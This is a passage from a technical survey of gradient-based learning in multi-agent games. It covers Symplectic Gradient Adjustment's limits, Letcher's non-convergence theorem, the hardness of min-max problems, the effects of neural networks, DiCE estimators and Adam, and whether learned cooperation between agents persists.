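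The approach is still common. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) trained pairs of agents in Cleanup and Harvest, and the researchers chose the constants 0.3 and 0.6 for their method in Harvest. In Cleanup, in most pairs trained with one of the baselines, one agent cleaned and the other collected almost all the apples. The new method reduced this inequality and encouraged both agents to clean.

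The claim of cooperation without hand-designed rewards holds in the public goods game, where the group objective can be the sum of payoffs. It also holds for FCGrad if a tuned weight does not count as part of the reward. In both cases, the designer still decides that the agents should value the group's welfare. The agents then learn which actions serve it, for example that some of them must clean in Cleanup.

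## Where non-convex losses break the guarantees

A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Neural networks rarely have convex losses, and even the one-shot prisoner's dilemma has non-convex losses when players use logistic strategies. SGA's convergence theorem holds without convexity, but only for learners that start close enough to a stable fixed point and use a small enough λ. It does not guarantee that such a point exists, or give bounds on the starting distance or λ.

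### What a local theorem leaves open

Two games from Letcher and colleagues illustrate these gaps. In one, both players have the loss xy, and the only fixed point is the origin. This point is a Nash equilibrium but is not stable, so the theorem does not apply.

In the other game, with losses x³ + xy and −xy, the origin is stable but is not a local Nash equilibrium. With λ = 1, the SGA update is

(3x² + y + x, 3x² + y − x),

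and its dot product with (x, y) is x² + y² + 3x²(x + y). This is positive everywhere within 0.23 of the origin, except at the origin itself, so learners who start there and take small steps reach it. Learners who start at (−1, 0) do not. With α = 0.1, x falls below −8 in six steps and keeps falling. Both players' losses fall as well, so neither has a reason to turn back. Letcher and colleagues argued that player 1's gain from leaving the origin would not last, but that is true only nearby.

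The safe range for λ runs from 0 to 4/κ, where κ is the gap between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of S at the fixed point. A designer can't know κ before finding that point, and estimating it from S elsewhere can give the wrong limit. In the game with x³, S has eigenvalues 6x and 0. At x = 1 the gap is 6, which gives a limit of 2/3, but at the origin the gap is zero and any positive λ works. In a game where the gap is larger at the fixed point than where it is measured, the estimated limit would be too high. The limit also depends on the units of the losses, since multiplying every loss by ten divides the limit by ten. A designer can choose a tiny λ to be safe, but SGA then barely differs from plain gradient learning.

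### When the sign test has no right answer

SGA's rule for the sign of λ uses ξ · ∇H to tell stable points from unstable ones. If S has eigenvalues of both signs, this number can be positive or negative near the same fixed point. Take the losses

x²/2 + xy for player 1 and −y²/4 − xy for player 2.

Here S has eigenvalues 1 and −1/2, and ξ · ∇H is ξ₁² − ½ξ₂², where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the two entries of ξ. At (1, 0), ξ is (1, −1) and this dot product is 0.5, positive as it would be near a stable point. At (1, −1), ξ is (0, −0.5) and the dot product is −0.125, negative as it would be near an unstable point. The other dot product in the rule is positive at both points, so λ changes sign as the players move around the origin.

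The origin is the best nearby choice for player 1 and the worst for player 2. It is not a stable fixed point, because S has a negative eigenvalue, and it is not a strict saddle, because both eigenvalues of J have positive real parts. SGA's theorems about stable fixed points and strict saddles therefore don't cover it. Plain gradient learners that start nearby and take small steps converge to it. The published version of SGA does too, because the 0.1 in its sign rule makes λ positive close to any fixed point. Player 2 then ends up at a point where moving in either direction would lower its loss.

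### A game that defeats every reasonable method

For a single loss, gradient descent has a global guarantee even without convexity. If the loss is smooth, grows without limit in every direction and has isolated points of zero slope, then from any starting point, gradient descent with a small enough step size converges to one of those points.

Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, proved that no learning method can offer the same for games without giving up something basic. Letcher calls a method reasonable if it meets two conditions:

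- It stops only where ξ is zero.
- With suitable settings, it has zero probability of converging to an unstable point, where S has only negative eigenvalues and every player is at a local peak of its own loss.

The simplest of Letcher's games is zero-sum. Player 1 has the loss

xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4,

and player 2 has the same loss with its sign reversed, so

ξ = (y − x + x³, −x − y + y³).

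Both entries are zero when y = x(1 − x²) and x = −y(1 − y²). If x and y are not zero, multiplying these equations and dividing by xy gives (1 − x²)(1 − y²) = −1, so one variable has absolute value above 1 and the other below 1. But if either variable has absolute value below 1, the equations force the other below 1 too. This is a contradiction, so the origin is the only fixed point. S is minus the identity matrix there, so the origin is unstable.

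The dot product of ξ with the position (x, y) is x⁴ + y⁴ − x² − y², which is negative within a distance of 1 from the origin and positive beyond a distance of √2. Since players step against ξ, plain gradient learners with small steps move outwards when near the origin and inwards when far from it. They end up in the ring between these distances, which contains no fixed point, so they never stop moving. A different update rule can change their path, but it cannot add a fixed point there without breaking the first condition.

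In a zero-sum game, a method could also let the parameters run off to infinity, where one player's loss may fall without limit. Letcher's main theorem closes this exit with losses that both grow without limit in every direction:

- Player 1: x⁶/6 − x²/2 + xy + ¼(y⁴/(1 + x²) − x⁴/(1 + y²))
- Player 2: y⁶/6 − y²/2 − xy − ¼(y⁴/(1 + x²) − x⁴/(1 + y²))

The only fixed point is again the origin, which is unstable. Any method must therefore send both losses to infinity, converge to the unstable point, stop where some player could still improve, or keep moving forever. Letcher tried ten methods on this game, including plain gradient learning, SGA, consensus optimization, LookAhead, LOLA and SOS. In 1000 runs with a step size of 0.01, none of them settled. For the zero-sum game, Letcher proved that all ten almost surely fail to settle if their step sizes and consensus optimization's λ are small enough.

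For SGA, the proof uses the sign rule without the added 0.1, so λ is −1 near the origin, which pushes players away. With the 0.1, λ would be 1 there, and the correction's inward pull would almost exactly cancel the outward push. With α = 0.01, players who start close to the origin would circle it at a distance of about 0.16. They would still not converge, but they would stay near the one point a reasonable method should avoid.

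The problem persists even when the game has a stable point. For any reasonable method and any fixed distribution of starting parameters over a bounded region, Letcher constructs a game whose only fixed point is stable, but which the method misses with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The construction changes the losses inside a tiny circle around the origin and leaves the gradients outside unchanged, so players who never enter the circle behave exactly as they did when the origin was unstable.

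Letcher also proved that in the first two games, no reasonable method whose parameters stay bounded has a continuous measure of progress. Such a measure is bounded below and falls at every step until the players settle, as a single loss does under gradient descent. Balduzzi and colleagues listed the lack of a progress measure among the problems of gradient learning, and Letcher's proof shows that this problem has no general solution for such methods.

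For cooperation, the first condition matters most. A group-welfare method deliberately stops where individual players could still gain, so by Letcher's definition it is not reasonable, and the theorem does not limit it. In the game with two growing losses, the interactions cancel in the total, which is

x⁶/6 − x²/2 + y⁶/6 − y²/2.

The global guarantee for single losses applies to gradient descent on this total, so from almost any start it settles where x and y are each 1 or −1. The total loss there is −2/3, compared with 0 at the origin. At (1, 1), however, player 1 has a loss of 2/3 and player 2 a loss of −4/3, and player 1 could reduce its own loss by lowering x. Group learning settles at this point only because player 1 accepts a higher loss than it would have at the origin.

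### Loops that attract learners

Letcher's theorem does not cover how often learners end up in a loop or how hard it is to leave one. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, studied this for games where one player minimizes a function that the other maximizes. They showed that with noisy gradients and step sizes that shrink over time, a wide range of methods eventually follow the path that plain gradient learners would take with infinitely small steps. If that path leads into an attracting loop, methods that start close enough to the loop stay in it with high probability.

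One of their examples makes a tiny change to the xy game. Player 1 minimizes and player 2 maximizes

xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4),

where ε is small and positive. With infinitely small steps, half the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate ε(y² − y⁴). Over one nearly circular lap at distance r, this averages

ε(r²/2 − 3r⁴/8),

which is zero when r² = 4/3. Players closer in drift outwards and players further out drift inwards, so they all approach a loop about 1.15 from the origin. The loop contains no fixed point.

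The extra-gradient method, which uses the gradient at a predicted next position, solves the exact xy game but cannot escape this loop. Hsieh and colleagues explain the difference with a theorem about dynamical systems. In the exact game, every circle around the origin is a possible path. Almost any small change to the game destroys this arrangement, while attracting loops survive such changes. The xy game is therefore unusual, and success there is weak evidence that a method will settle in other games. Much of the early evidence for SGA came from games of this type.

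Leaving the loop is not always an improvement. Hsieh and colleagues found that consensus optimization escapes the loop and converges to the origin, where player 2's choice is the worst one nearby. SGA with a fixed λ above ε/2 also converges to the origin if its steps are small.

Another of their examples uses

x(y − 0.45) + φ(x) − φ(y), where φ(z) = z²/4 − z⁴/2 + z⁶/6.

The only fixed point is near (0.08, 0.41). An unstable loop surrounds it, and learners who start outside that loop move towards a larger, attracting one. In a simulation with λ = 0.2, SGA ended up in almost the same outer loop as the methods that use only first derivatives. The printed proof that this outer loop exists mistakenly relies on players moving inwards everywhere on the circle where x² + y² = 2. At (1, 1), they move outwards. The argument works for the ring where x² + y² lies between 1.3 and 4.

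Hsieh and colleagues describe the fixed point as a desirable solution that learners miss. Plain gradient learners do converge to it from nearby, but S has eigenvalues of about 0.46 and −0.37 there, and player 2 could gain by moving in either direction. The fixed point is also another case where SGA's sign test is unreliable. The example therefore shows that learners can get stuck in loops, but not that the loops keep them from a good outcome.

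### Hardness for every algorithm

A different kind of algorithm might find a local solution where gradient learning goes in circles, but results on computational complexity make it unlikely that any algorithm can do so quickly in every game. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) proves that deciding whether a min-max point exists is NP-hard, even for a smooth function. When the players' choices have linear constraints, a sufficiently rough approximate local solution always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems, including computing a Nash equilibrium, that always have a solution but for which no fast general algorithm is known.

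That proof relied on coupled constraints, where the choices open to one player depend on what the other does. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) proved that when the two players have different constraints, the problem is PPAD-hard even if the function is bilinear, like xy. Most learning problems don't have coupled constraints, because each agent's parameters have their own range.

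In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) removed this restriction by letting each player choose numbers between 0 and 1 independently of the other. The task is to find a point where neither player can gain more than a small amount ε by moving along its own gradient. They proved that this is PPAD-hard, so no algorithm can do it in time polynomial in 1/ε unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time.

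Hardness proofs for Nash equilibria often rely on one player imitating the other. This fails in a zero-sum game, because if one player gains by imitating, the other loses and has a reason to move away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead combine two hard problems in one game, so that any solution of the game solves at least one of them.

Two-player zero-sum games are a special case of differentiable games, so an algorithm that quickly found such local solutions in every differentiable game would also find them quickly in zero-sum games. The result does not imply that any particular social dilemma is hard to solve. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is easy to find, and it is such a solution because neither player can gain by moving within the permitted range.

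### Equilibria that policy gradient avoids

The games so far were built to cause trouble. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, found similar failures in a standard model from control theory. Several players steer one system, much as two operators might control valves on the same reservoir. The system's state z changes according to

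z(t + 1) = Fz(t) + Σ Gᵢuᵢ(t),

where uᵢ is player i's action and F and Gᵢ are fixed matrices. Each player sets uᵢ = −Kᵢz, learns the matrix Kᵢ, and pays a cost that is quadratic in the state and in its own action. The players can have different costs, so their interests may partly agree.

The costs are not convex in the learned matrices, but under mild conditions ξ is zero exactly at the Nash equilibria, so any learners who settle have found an equilibrium. However, an equilibrium can be a strict saddle. Players who start at a random point near such an equilibrium have zero probability of converging to it by policy gradient, which is gradient learning applied to strategies. Mazumdar and colleagues generated many two-player games with this property and saw learners enter loops whose average was not an equilibrium either.

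SGA does not help here, because with small λ and small steps it also avoids strict saddles. Avoiding them is sensible when all players share one loss, since a saddle is then never the best point nearby. But if a game's only equilibrium is a strict saddle, neither method has an equilibrium to converge to.

Convergence is much more reliable in zero-sum versions of the model. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) reports that methods in which one player leads and the other follows converge to the Nash equilibrium from any permitted starting point.

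### Structure that restores convergence

The main reply to these negative results is that worst cases may be rare in practice. Letcher leaves open whether endless loops arise in large games such as GANs or multi-agent reinforcement learning, and Hsieh and colleagues do not claim that loops are the main cause of failure in GANs. But the loops persist under small changes and appear in many linear-quadratic examples, which suggests they are more than curiosities. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, though, the main problem so far has been that learners settle on defection rather than failing to settle at all.

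Another reply is to consider only games with more structure. Letcher lists several classes of games for which researchers had proved global convergence of at least one method by 2020. All are zero-sum except potential and Hamiltonian games. In one of the zero-sum classes, each player's gradient stays large as long as its loss is far from the best it could achieve against the other's current choice. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) still describe the known positive results for non-convex min-max problems as either local or dependent on extra structure.

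No zero-sum game is a social dilemma, because the total payoff is constant and the players cannot all do better together. Some potential games are social dilemmas, such as the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where descent on the potential leads to defection. In Hamiltonian games, where SGA works best, it can also converge to a point where both players do worse than they could. An example from Letcher and colleagues, with its two constants set to 2, has the losses x(y − 2) and −(x − 2)y. SGA with a positive λ and small steps reaches (2, 2) from every start, and both losses are 0 there. Both players would do better at (3, 1), where the losses are −3 and −1.

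Monotone games are a broader class. A game is monotone if S has no negative eigenvalue at any setting of the parameters, and strongly monotone if all the eigenvalues of S stay above some positive number m. If w* is a fixed point of a strongly monotone game, then

ξ(w) · (w − w*) ≥ m‖w − w*‖²

at every other setting w. Each sufficiently small step against ξ therefore brings the players closer to w*, and there can be only one such point. The quantity H also falls at every small step, so these games have the measure of progress that Letcher's games lack.

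Some social dilemmas are strongly monotone. One is the example from the discussion of AgA, with losses

x²/2 + x − y for player 1 and y²/2 − x + y for player 2.

J is the identity matrix everywhere, so plain gradient learners converge from any start. They stop at (−1, −1), where each has a loss of 1/2, although both would have a loss of 0 at (0, 0). SGA takes the same path because A is zero, so the global guarantee ensures that it also reaches this selfish outcome.

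The public goods game is also monotone, since its Jacobian is zero. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs −1, −3, 0 and −2 is monotone too if the players adjust their probabilities of cooperating directly. Defecting gains a player exactly 1 point whatever the partner does, so J is again zero. If the players instead adjust the parameters of a logistic function that gives those probabilities, their losses are non-convex in the parameters but still linear, and therefore convex, in the probabilities. This is a simple case of hidden convexity. Plain gradient learners in this game approach defection from every starting point.

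The repeated game with memory-one strategies, by contrast, is not monotone in the players' probabilities, so convergence theorems for monotone games do not cover the form of the dilemma in which self-interested players can sustain cooperation. In a monotone game with a convex set of permitted strategies, any point halfway between two equilibria must also satisfy the first-order conditions for an equilibrium, so no player can gain by a small move along its own gradient. With the same payoffs and γ = 0.96, mutual tit-for-tat and permanent defection are both equilibria. Halfway between them, each player cooperates with probability 0.5 in the first round and after the partner cooperates, and never cooperates after the partner defects. The gap between the two responses is 0.5, just short of the 0.52 needed for cooperation to benefit a player, so each player would gain by cooperating slightly less,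 which could not happen in a monotone game.

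## What neural networks and sampled gradients do to the adjustment

In most of the games so far, players adjusted their strategies directly or through a logistic function, and they knew their exact gradients. In larger games, a player adjusts the weights of a neural network that produces the strategy and estimates the gradient from sampled play. Both changes affect what SGA can correct.

### A network cannot create rotation

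Let w be the list of numbers that determine play, such as contributions or probabilities of cooperating, and let u be the list of all network parameters. D is the matrix of derivatives of w with respect to u. If each player has its own network, the chain rule gives the simultaneous gradient in u as Dᵀξ, where ξ is still the simultaneous gradient in w. Differentiating again gives the game Jacobian in u:

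DᵀJD + K.

K is the sum of the strategy numbers' second-derivative matrices, each weighted by the matching entry of ξ. These matrices are symmetric, so K adds nothing to the antisymmetric part, which is DᵀAD.

If A is zero in the original game, it therefore stays zero for every architecture and every setting of the weights. So networks of any size leave SGA without a correction in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, just as they do in the public goods game. (Agents that share one network, as most did in the AgA experiments, have no parameters of their own, so this calculation does not cover them.)

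Where A is not zero, the network changes the strength of the correction. The SGA update in u is

Dᵀ(ξ + λAᵀDDᵀξ),

so the correction contains an extra factor of DDᵀ. Take the prisoner's dilemma with player 2's payoffs doubled, where both players cooperate half the time. If they adjust their probabilities directly, player 2 starts to cooperate more when λ exceeds 4. With logistic strategies, DDᵀ is 1/16 times the identity matrix, which raises the threshold to the 64 found earlier. If each player adds up 100 parameters before applying the logistic function, DDᵀ is 100 times larger and the threshold drops to 0.64. All three versions describe the same game and the same behaviour, so a λ that suits one network may be far too weak or too strong for another.

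### Why the convergence theorem stops applying

A small game shows what else a network changes. Let the losses be

½(x − 1)² + xy for player 1 and ½y² − xy for player 2.

Here ξ = (x + y − 1, y − x), and the only fixed point is (½, ½). S is the identity matrix, so the game is strongly monotone. Plain gradient learners therefore reach the fixed point from any starting point if their steps are small enough.

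Now let player 1 produce x with a tiny network that multiplies two weights, x = ab, while player 2 still controls y directly. The simultaneous gradient becomes

(b(ab + y − 1), a(ab + y − 1), y − ab).

Every point with ab = ½ and y = ½ is now a fixed point, so the single fixed point has become a curve. On this curve, the first two rows of the game Jacobian are b(b, a, 1) and a(b, a, 1), which are proportional, so the Jacobian is not invertible. The same happens whenever the networks have more parameters than there are strategy numbers, because K is zero where ξ is zero, which leaves only DᵀJD, and its rank cannot exceed that of J.

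A network that plays Cleanup may have fewer parameters than there are situations to respond to, so counting parameters does not show whether its Jacobian is singular at fixed points. It usually is, though, because many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Doubling the weights into a ReLU and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged, so fixed points again form curves. In the 16-cluster test of Letcher and colleagues, each of the GAN's networks had six layers of 384 ReLUs, so SGA's convergence theorem does not cover even this early success.

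Vater and colleagues assume an invertible Jacobian to rule out a continuum of equilibria, which they describe as usually unstable. The continuum in this example is harmless because every point on the curve produces the same play. A version of the theorem still holds as long as D has full rank, meaning that small parameter changes can move the strategy numbers in every direction. Near the curve, the strategies under SGA behave like those in a game whose Jacobian is RJR, where R is the square root of DDᵀ. This Jacobian meets the theorem's conditions if J does. The players still converge to the strategy (½, ½), but the starting point determines which a and b produce it.

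The guaranteed range for λ now depends on the weights, because κ must be computed from RSR instead of S. In the original game, κ is zero and any positive λ works. At a = 2 and b = ¼, κ is about 3.06 and the guarantee holds only up to λ = 1.31.

### Fixed points that only the network has

The simultaneous gradient in u is Dᵀξ, so it can be zero where ξ is not. This happens when D loses rank in such a way that no small change in a player's parameters moves its strategy in the direction that would improve its payoff.

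| How player 1 produces x | Fixed points from the game | Additional fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | x = y = ½ | None |
| x = ab | ab = y = ½ | a = b = y = 0 |
| x = b × max(0, a) | ab = y = ½ with a > 0 | Every point with a < 0 and y = 0 |

At the additional points, x and y are both 0, and player 1 has a loss of ½. Player 1 could reduce this loss to 0 by raising x to 1, but its gradient is zero.

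The extra point in the second row is a strict saddle, because the Jacobian there has eigenvalues 1, 1 and −1. Players who start nearby almost always leave, though slowly at first. With α = 0.1 and a = b = 0.001, the weights grow by about 10 per cent per step.

The points in the third row are worse because player 1's ReLU is dead, so it outputs 0 and small changes to a or b have no effect. SGA cannot provide a direction of escape, since its correction is also zero wherever the simultaneous gradient is zero. Group gradients, AgA and LOLA do not help either, because every term in player 1's update contains a derivative with respect to a or b.

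A dead unit can also make a player look cooperative. Suppose a player in the public goods game contributes 1 − max(0, v) and adjusts v. If v starts above zero, it rises until the player contributes nothing. If v starts below zero, it never changes, and the player keeps contributing its full budget. With starting values spread evenly between −1 and 1, half of the players would end up as full contributors, although the game has no fixed point there and none of them has learned to cooperate. One way to detect this is to lower the multiplier below 1, so that contributing also harms the group, and check whether the players still contribute, as these would.

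Saturated units are a milder case. A logistic output of 0.999 has a derivative of about 0.001, so a player can stay near full cooperation or full defection for a long time without being at a fixed point.

### Estimating second derivatives from sampled play

Reinforcement learning agents usually cannot differentiate their expected return directly, because it depends on the environment and on random actions. A policy-gradient method instead plays some rounds, multiplies each return by the log-probability of the actions that led to it, and differentiates the average, which is called a surrogate. The surrogate's first derivative is correct on average, but its second derivative is not.

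Suppose a player cooperates with probability p and earns 1 when it cooperates and 0 otherwise. Its expected return is p, which has a first derivative of 1 and a second derivative of 0. The surrogate is log p in rounds where the player cooperates and 0 in the others. Its first derivative in a cooperative round is 1/p, and such rounds occur with probability p, so the average is 1, the correct value. Its second derivative in a cooperative round is −1/p², so the average is −1/p, or −2 at p = ½, instead of 0. The second derivative is wrong because the surrogate holds the sampled rounds fixed, even though changing p also changes how often the player cooperates.

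The error is worse for SGA. The log-probability of player 1's action depends only on player 1's parameters, so differentiating player 1's gradient with respect to player 2's parameters gives zero. All blocks of J that link the players are therefore zero, and so is A. A program that differentiates the surrogate twice would run without an error message, but its SGA learners would be plain gradient learners. LookAhead and LOLA would lose their corrections in the same way.

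DiCE, an estimator published by Foerster and others in 2018, repairs this by replacing the logarithm with a ratio of the sampled actions' probability to the same probability held constant. In the example, the ratio is p/p₀, where p₀ equals the current p but is held constant during differentiation. The ratio is always 1, its first derivative averages 1 and its second derivative is 0, all of which are correct. With two players, the ratio is (p/p₀)(q/q₀) when both cooperate. Its derivative with respect to both p and q is 1/(p₀q₀), so the estimator keeps the link between the players. In longer games, DiCE multiplies each reward by the ratio for all actions up to that point.

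DiCE's estimates are correct on average but still noisy. The next table shows these estimates from a single round of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, when both players adjust their probabilities directly and cooperate half the time.

| Outcome | Player 1's slope, ξ₁ | Change of ξ₁ with q | Upper-right entry of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −6 | −12 | 0 |
| Only player 1 cooperates | 0 | 0 | −10 |
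| Only player 2 cooperates | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Both defect | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Average (the true value) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 5.7 | 11.8 | 7.1 |

The players need about 1,500 rounds to estimate the slope with a standard error of a tenth of its true value, and about 14,000 to estimate the second derivative with the same relative error.

A is zero in this game, but its estimate from a finite sample usually isn't, so SGA adds a correction that is only noise. If a program estimates A and ξ from the same N rounds, the noise does not average out, because the errors in the two estimates are correlated. The estimated product Aᵀξ has an average of 25/N for each player, where a positive number means a push towards defection. With ten rounds per update and λ = 1, this push is 2.5, which is stronger than the true slope of 1.5. Subtracting the average payoff of 2.25 from every return, a common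 way to reduce noise, cuts the bias to 2.5/N. Estimating A and ξ from separate rounds removes the bias.

Letcher and colleagues considered methods without second-order terms especially interesting for this reason, and Advantage Alignment and FCGrad are later examples.

### What a step costs

For networks with a million parameters in total, J has 10¹² entries and would take up about 4 terabytes at four bytes per entry. SGA never stores it. The update needs only Aᵀξ, which equals ½(Jᵀξ − Jξ), and each of the two extra passes mentioned earlier computes one of these Jacobian-vector products:

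- Jξ is the rate at which the simultaneous gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction ξ. Forward-mode differentiation, which carries derivatives along from a network's input to its output, computes it in one pass.
- Jᵀξ is the gradient of the dot product v · ξ, where v is a copy of the current ξ that the program holds constant. Ordinary backpropagation computes it.

In the game with losses xy and −xy, the first product is (−x, −y) and the second is (x, y). Subtracting the first from the second and halving the result gives (x, y), the correction found earlier.

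AgA uses the same trick for its second-order term. Li and colleagues timed each method over 50 runs of the two-player public goods game.

| Method | Time per step (ms) | Relative to plain learning | Total steps | Total time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient learning | 0.27 | 1.00 | 4272 | 1166 |
| Group gradient | 0.28 | 1.04 | 3252 | 910 |
| Reward mixing | 0.30 | 1.11 | 3887 | 1150 |
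| Consensus optimization | 0.68 | 2.52 | 4478 | 3042 |
| SGA | 0.72 | 2.67 | 4179 | 3008 |
| AgA | 0.74 | 2.74 | 1389 | 1035 |

Li and colleagues call AgA the most efficient method because it needed the fewest steps, but the group gradient took less time, 910 ms compared with 1,035 ms for AgA. AgA may also have needed fewer steps partly because its steps were larger in this game.

The game is so small that fixed overheads may account for much of these times. For large networks, the time to compute the products is still proportional to the number of parameters, so a step of SGA should still take only a small multiple of the time of a plain learning step. That ratio will be lower if simulating the environment takes most of the time. However, the additional rounds needed to estimate second derivatives could easily take longer than the differentiation.

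### Low-rank approximations

Low-rank SGA (LRSGA), a two-player method by Vater and colleagues, avoids computing second derivatives directly. Foglia and colleagues extended it to any number of players in May 2026 as MultiLRSGA. Both methods estimate the second derivatives from the gradients that players already compute.

Each player i keeps a matrix Mᵢ, an estimate of how its gradient changes with everyone's parameters. After a step s has changed all the parameters, and the player's gradient has changed by g, the player updates the estimate to

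Mᵢ + (g − Mᵢs)sᵀ / ‖s‖².

The new matrix predicts the latest change exactly, since multiplying it by s gives g, and it makes the same predictions as the old matrix for directions perpendicular to s. The method gets its name from the added matrix, which has rank one. The players then assemble an estimate of A from the blocks of these matrices and use it in the SGA update.

In the xy game, the upper-right entry of A is 1. If both players start at (1, 1) with their matrices at zero, α = 0.1 and λ = 1, their first step is a plain gradient step. The estimate of that entry is 0.5 after one step and 0.64 after two. So the correction starts weak and grows as the players move in different directions.

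Foglia and colleagues prove that MultiLRSGA converges to a stable Nash equilibrium, with an error that shrinks at least geometrically, if the players start close enough to it and their initial matrices are accurate enough. The central step bounds the error in A. If each player's matrix is within δ of the truth, the estimate of A is within (n − 1)δ, where n is the number of players. The theorem accordingly requires

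αλ(n − 1)L < 1,

where L limits how fast ξ can change. With five players instead of two, the product of α and λ may have to be four times smaller. The theorem also requires an invertible Jacobian and losses with three continuous derivatives, so it does not cover ReLU networks.

The only test of MultiLRSGA is the three-player one mentioned earlier. The players controlled four numbers between them, and their losses combined squared terms with smooth, bounded interaction terms. The second-derivative estimates started at random values. Foglia and colleagues compared the method only with plain gradient learning, not with SGA.

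Vater and colleagues compared LRSGA with SGA on a small neural-network task inspired by CLIP, a system that learns to match images with captions. LRSGA reached similar losses in less processor time. However, their version of SGA computed the blocks of second derivatives explicitly, which Jacobian-vector products make unnecessary, so the result is weak evidence that LRSGA is faster than a well-implemented SGA.

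LRSGA also loses the memory advantage of those products, because the matrices Mᵢ together have as many entries as J, even though each update has rank one. Foglia and colleagues acknowledge that storing these matrices may take too much memory for neural networks, and they plan a version that needs less.

### How Adam changes the dynamics

Researchers rarely train networks with plain gradient steps. The most common alternative, Adam, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. It moves the parameter by the first average divided by the square root of the second, with a small number ε added to keep the denominator from reaching zero. A constant β, often set to 0.9, determines how much weight the first average gives to past gradients, and another constant, ρ, does the same for the squared gradients.

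Feng, Ou and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games*, analysed games in which both opponents use Adam. A larger β can allow larger steps in ordinary minimization, but they proved that in zero-sum games where rotation dominates, a smaller β lets the players converge over a wider range of step sizes. In games like the one with losses xy and −xy, Adam diverges for every choice of its constants.

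Their formula also covers SGA's first experiment, with losses ½x² + 10xy and ½y² − 10xy. Subtracting ½y² from player 1's loss and ½x² from player 2's makes this game zero-sum without changing either player's gradient. Adam converges from nearby starting points if its step size divided by √ε is below these limits.

| β | Limit on the step size |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.055 |
| 0 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 |

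With β = 0, the limit matches the 2/101 for plain gradient learning. Raising β to 0.9 cuts the limit by a factor of 19, while a negative β, which partly reverses earlier gradients, raises it. Feng and colleagues then trained GANs on two image collections with two kinds of network. Lower β and higher ρ led to smaller gradients, and those GANs tended to produce better images. The theory assumes exact gradients, but the GAN experiments used sampled ones. Feng and colleagues leave games that are not zero-sum to future work.

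Adam can also undo part of SGA's correction. The published SGA algorithm passes its update to any optimizer, but the theorems assume that players follow the update itself. If β and ρ are zero and ε is negligible, Adam moves every parameter by the same amount, and the sign of each entry in the update sets only the direction. SGA then makes a difference only where it flips a sign. In the xy game with λ = 1, it flips one in half of all directions from the origin. At (1, 0.5), for example, plain gradient learning gives (0.5, −1) and SGA gives (1.5, −0.5), which have the same signs. In normal use, Adam averages over many steps, so the effect is less extreme, but the correction is no longer perpendicular to the original update.

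Rescaling can also introduce a correction that isn't needed. Letcher and colleagues discuss a game with losses xy and 2xy, where A is not zero even though both players want the same thing. They point out that optimizers that rescale each parameter's learning rate often produce such situations. Their remedy assigns units to the parameters and losses, as in physics, and makes the units match before computing A, which removes the correction in this game. For larger games, the remedy requires factorizing the blocks of second derivatives, which would lose the advantage of never writing them out.

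SGA can still be combined with such optimizers. The GANs that learned all 16 clusters with SGA used RMSProp, which divides by recent gradient sizes as Adam does but normally keeps no running average of the gradient itself. This corresponds to β = 0, which suits games with strong rotation much better than β = 0.9.

### Whether learned cooperation lasts

Most experiments end after measuring whether agents learn to cooperate. In *After Cooperation Is Learned* (October 2026), Hao, Yue and colleagues started with agents that already cooperated and kept training them. They used two games, each with two agents. In MinEx, each agent is better at producing one of two goods, and both gain if they specialize and trade. CleanUp-lite is a reduced version of Cleanup on a 5-by-4 grid. They counted cooperation as lost once agents had failed five consecutive checks.

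The researchers suspected that the critic, the part of the network that predicts future rewards and helps the agent judge its actions, might be causing such losses. The critic often shares layers with the part that chooses actions, so training the critic can change behaviour. The study compared three arrangements: a critic whose training could change the shared layers, the same critic prevented from changing them, and no critic. The researchers also multiplied all rewards by a constant between 0.25 and 4, which leaves every Nash equilibrium unchanged. In MinEx with Adam, they ran each combination 60 times.

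| Reward multiplier | Critic changes shared layers | Route blocked | No critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 lost cooperation | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 56 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 4 | 0 |

The relative size of the critic's gradient may explain this. In the shared layers, it was 1.4 times as large as the gradient for choosing actions at a multiplier of 0.25, and 56 times as large at a multiplier of 4. The game was the same in every row, so knowing that cooperation is an equilibrium was not enough to predict whether the agents would keep cooperating.

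The other combinations of game and optimizer gave different results. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes plain gradient steps from sampled data, none of the 225 MinEx runs lost cooperation. In CleanUp-lite with SGD, 11 of 20 runs lost it when the critic could change the shared layers and the multiplier was 4, and no other run did. In CleanUp-lite with Adam, all 300 runs lost it. Cooperation lasted about 21 of the 200 updates on average in runs without a critic and between 31 and 60 in runs with an unblocked critic, so the critic cannot be the main cause there.

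Cooperation held up better in the SGD runs than in the Adam runs, but the study does not isolate the effect of the optimizer. The Adam runs also capped the overall size of the gradient, while the SGD runs did not. Adam takes comparatively large steps when gradients are small, so SGD may have kept the agents cooperating partly because it changed their parameters less. The agents in CleanUp-lite had also learned to cooperate by imitating a scripted teacher, which does not guarantee that cooperation was a fixed point of their own learning. Some of them may have stopped cooperating because their rewards favoured defection, in which case a better optimizer would have led them to stop sooner.

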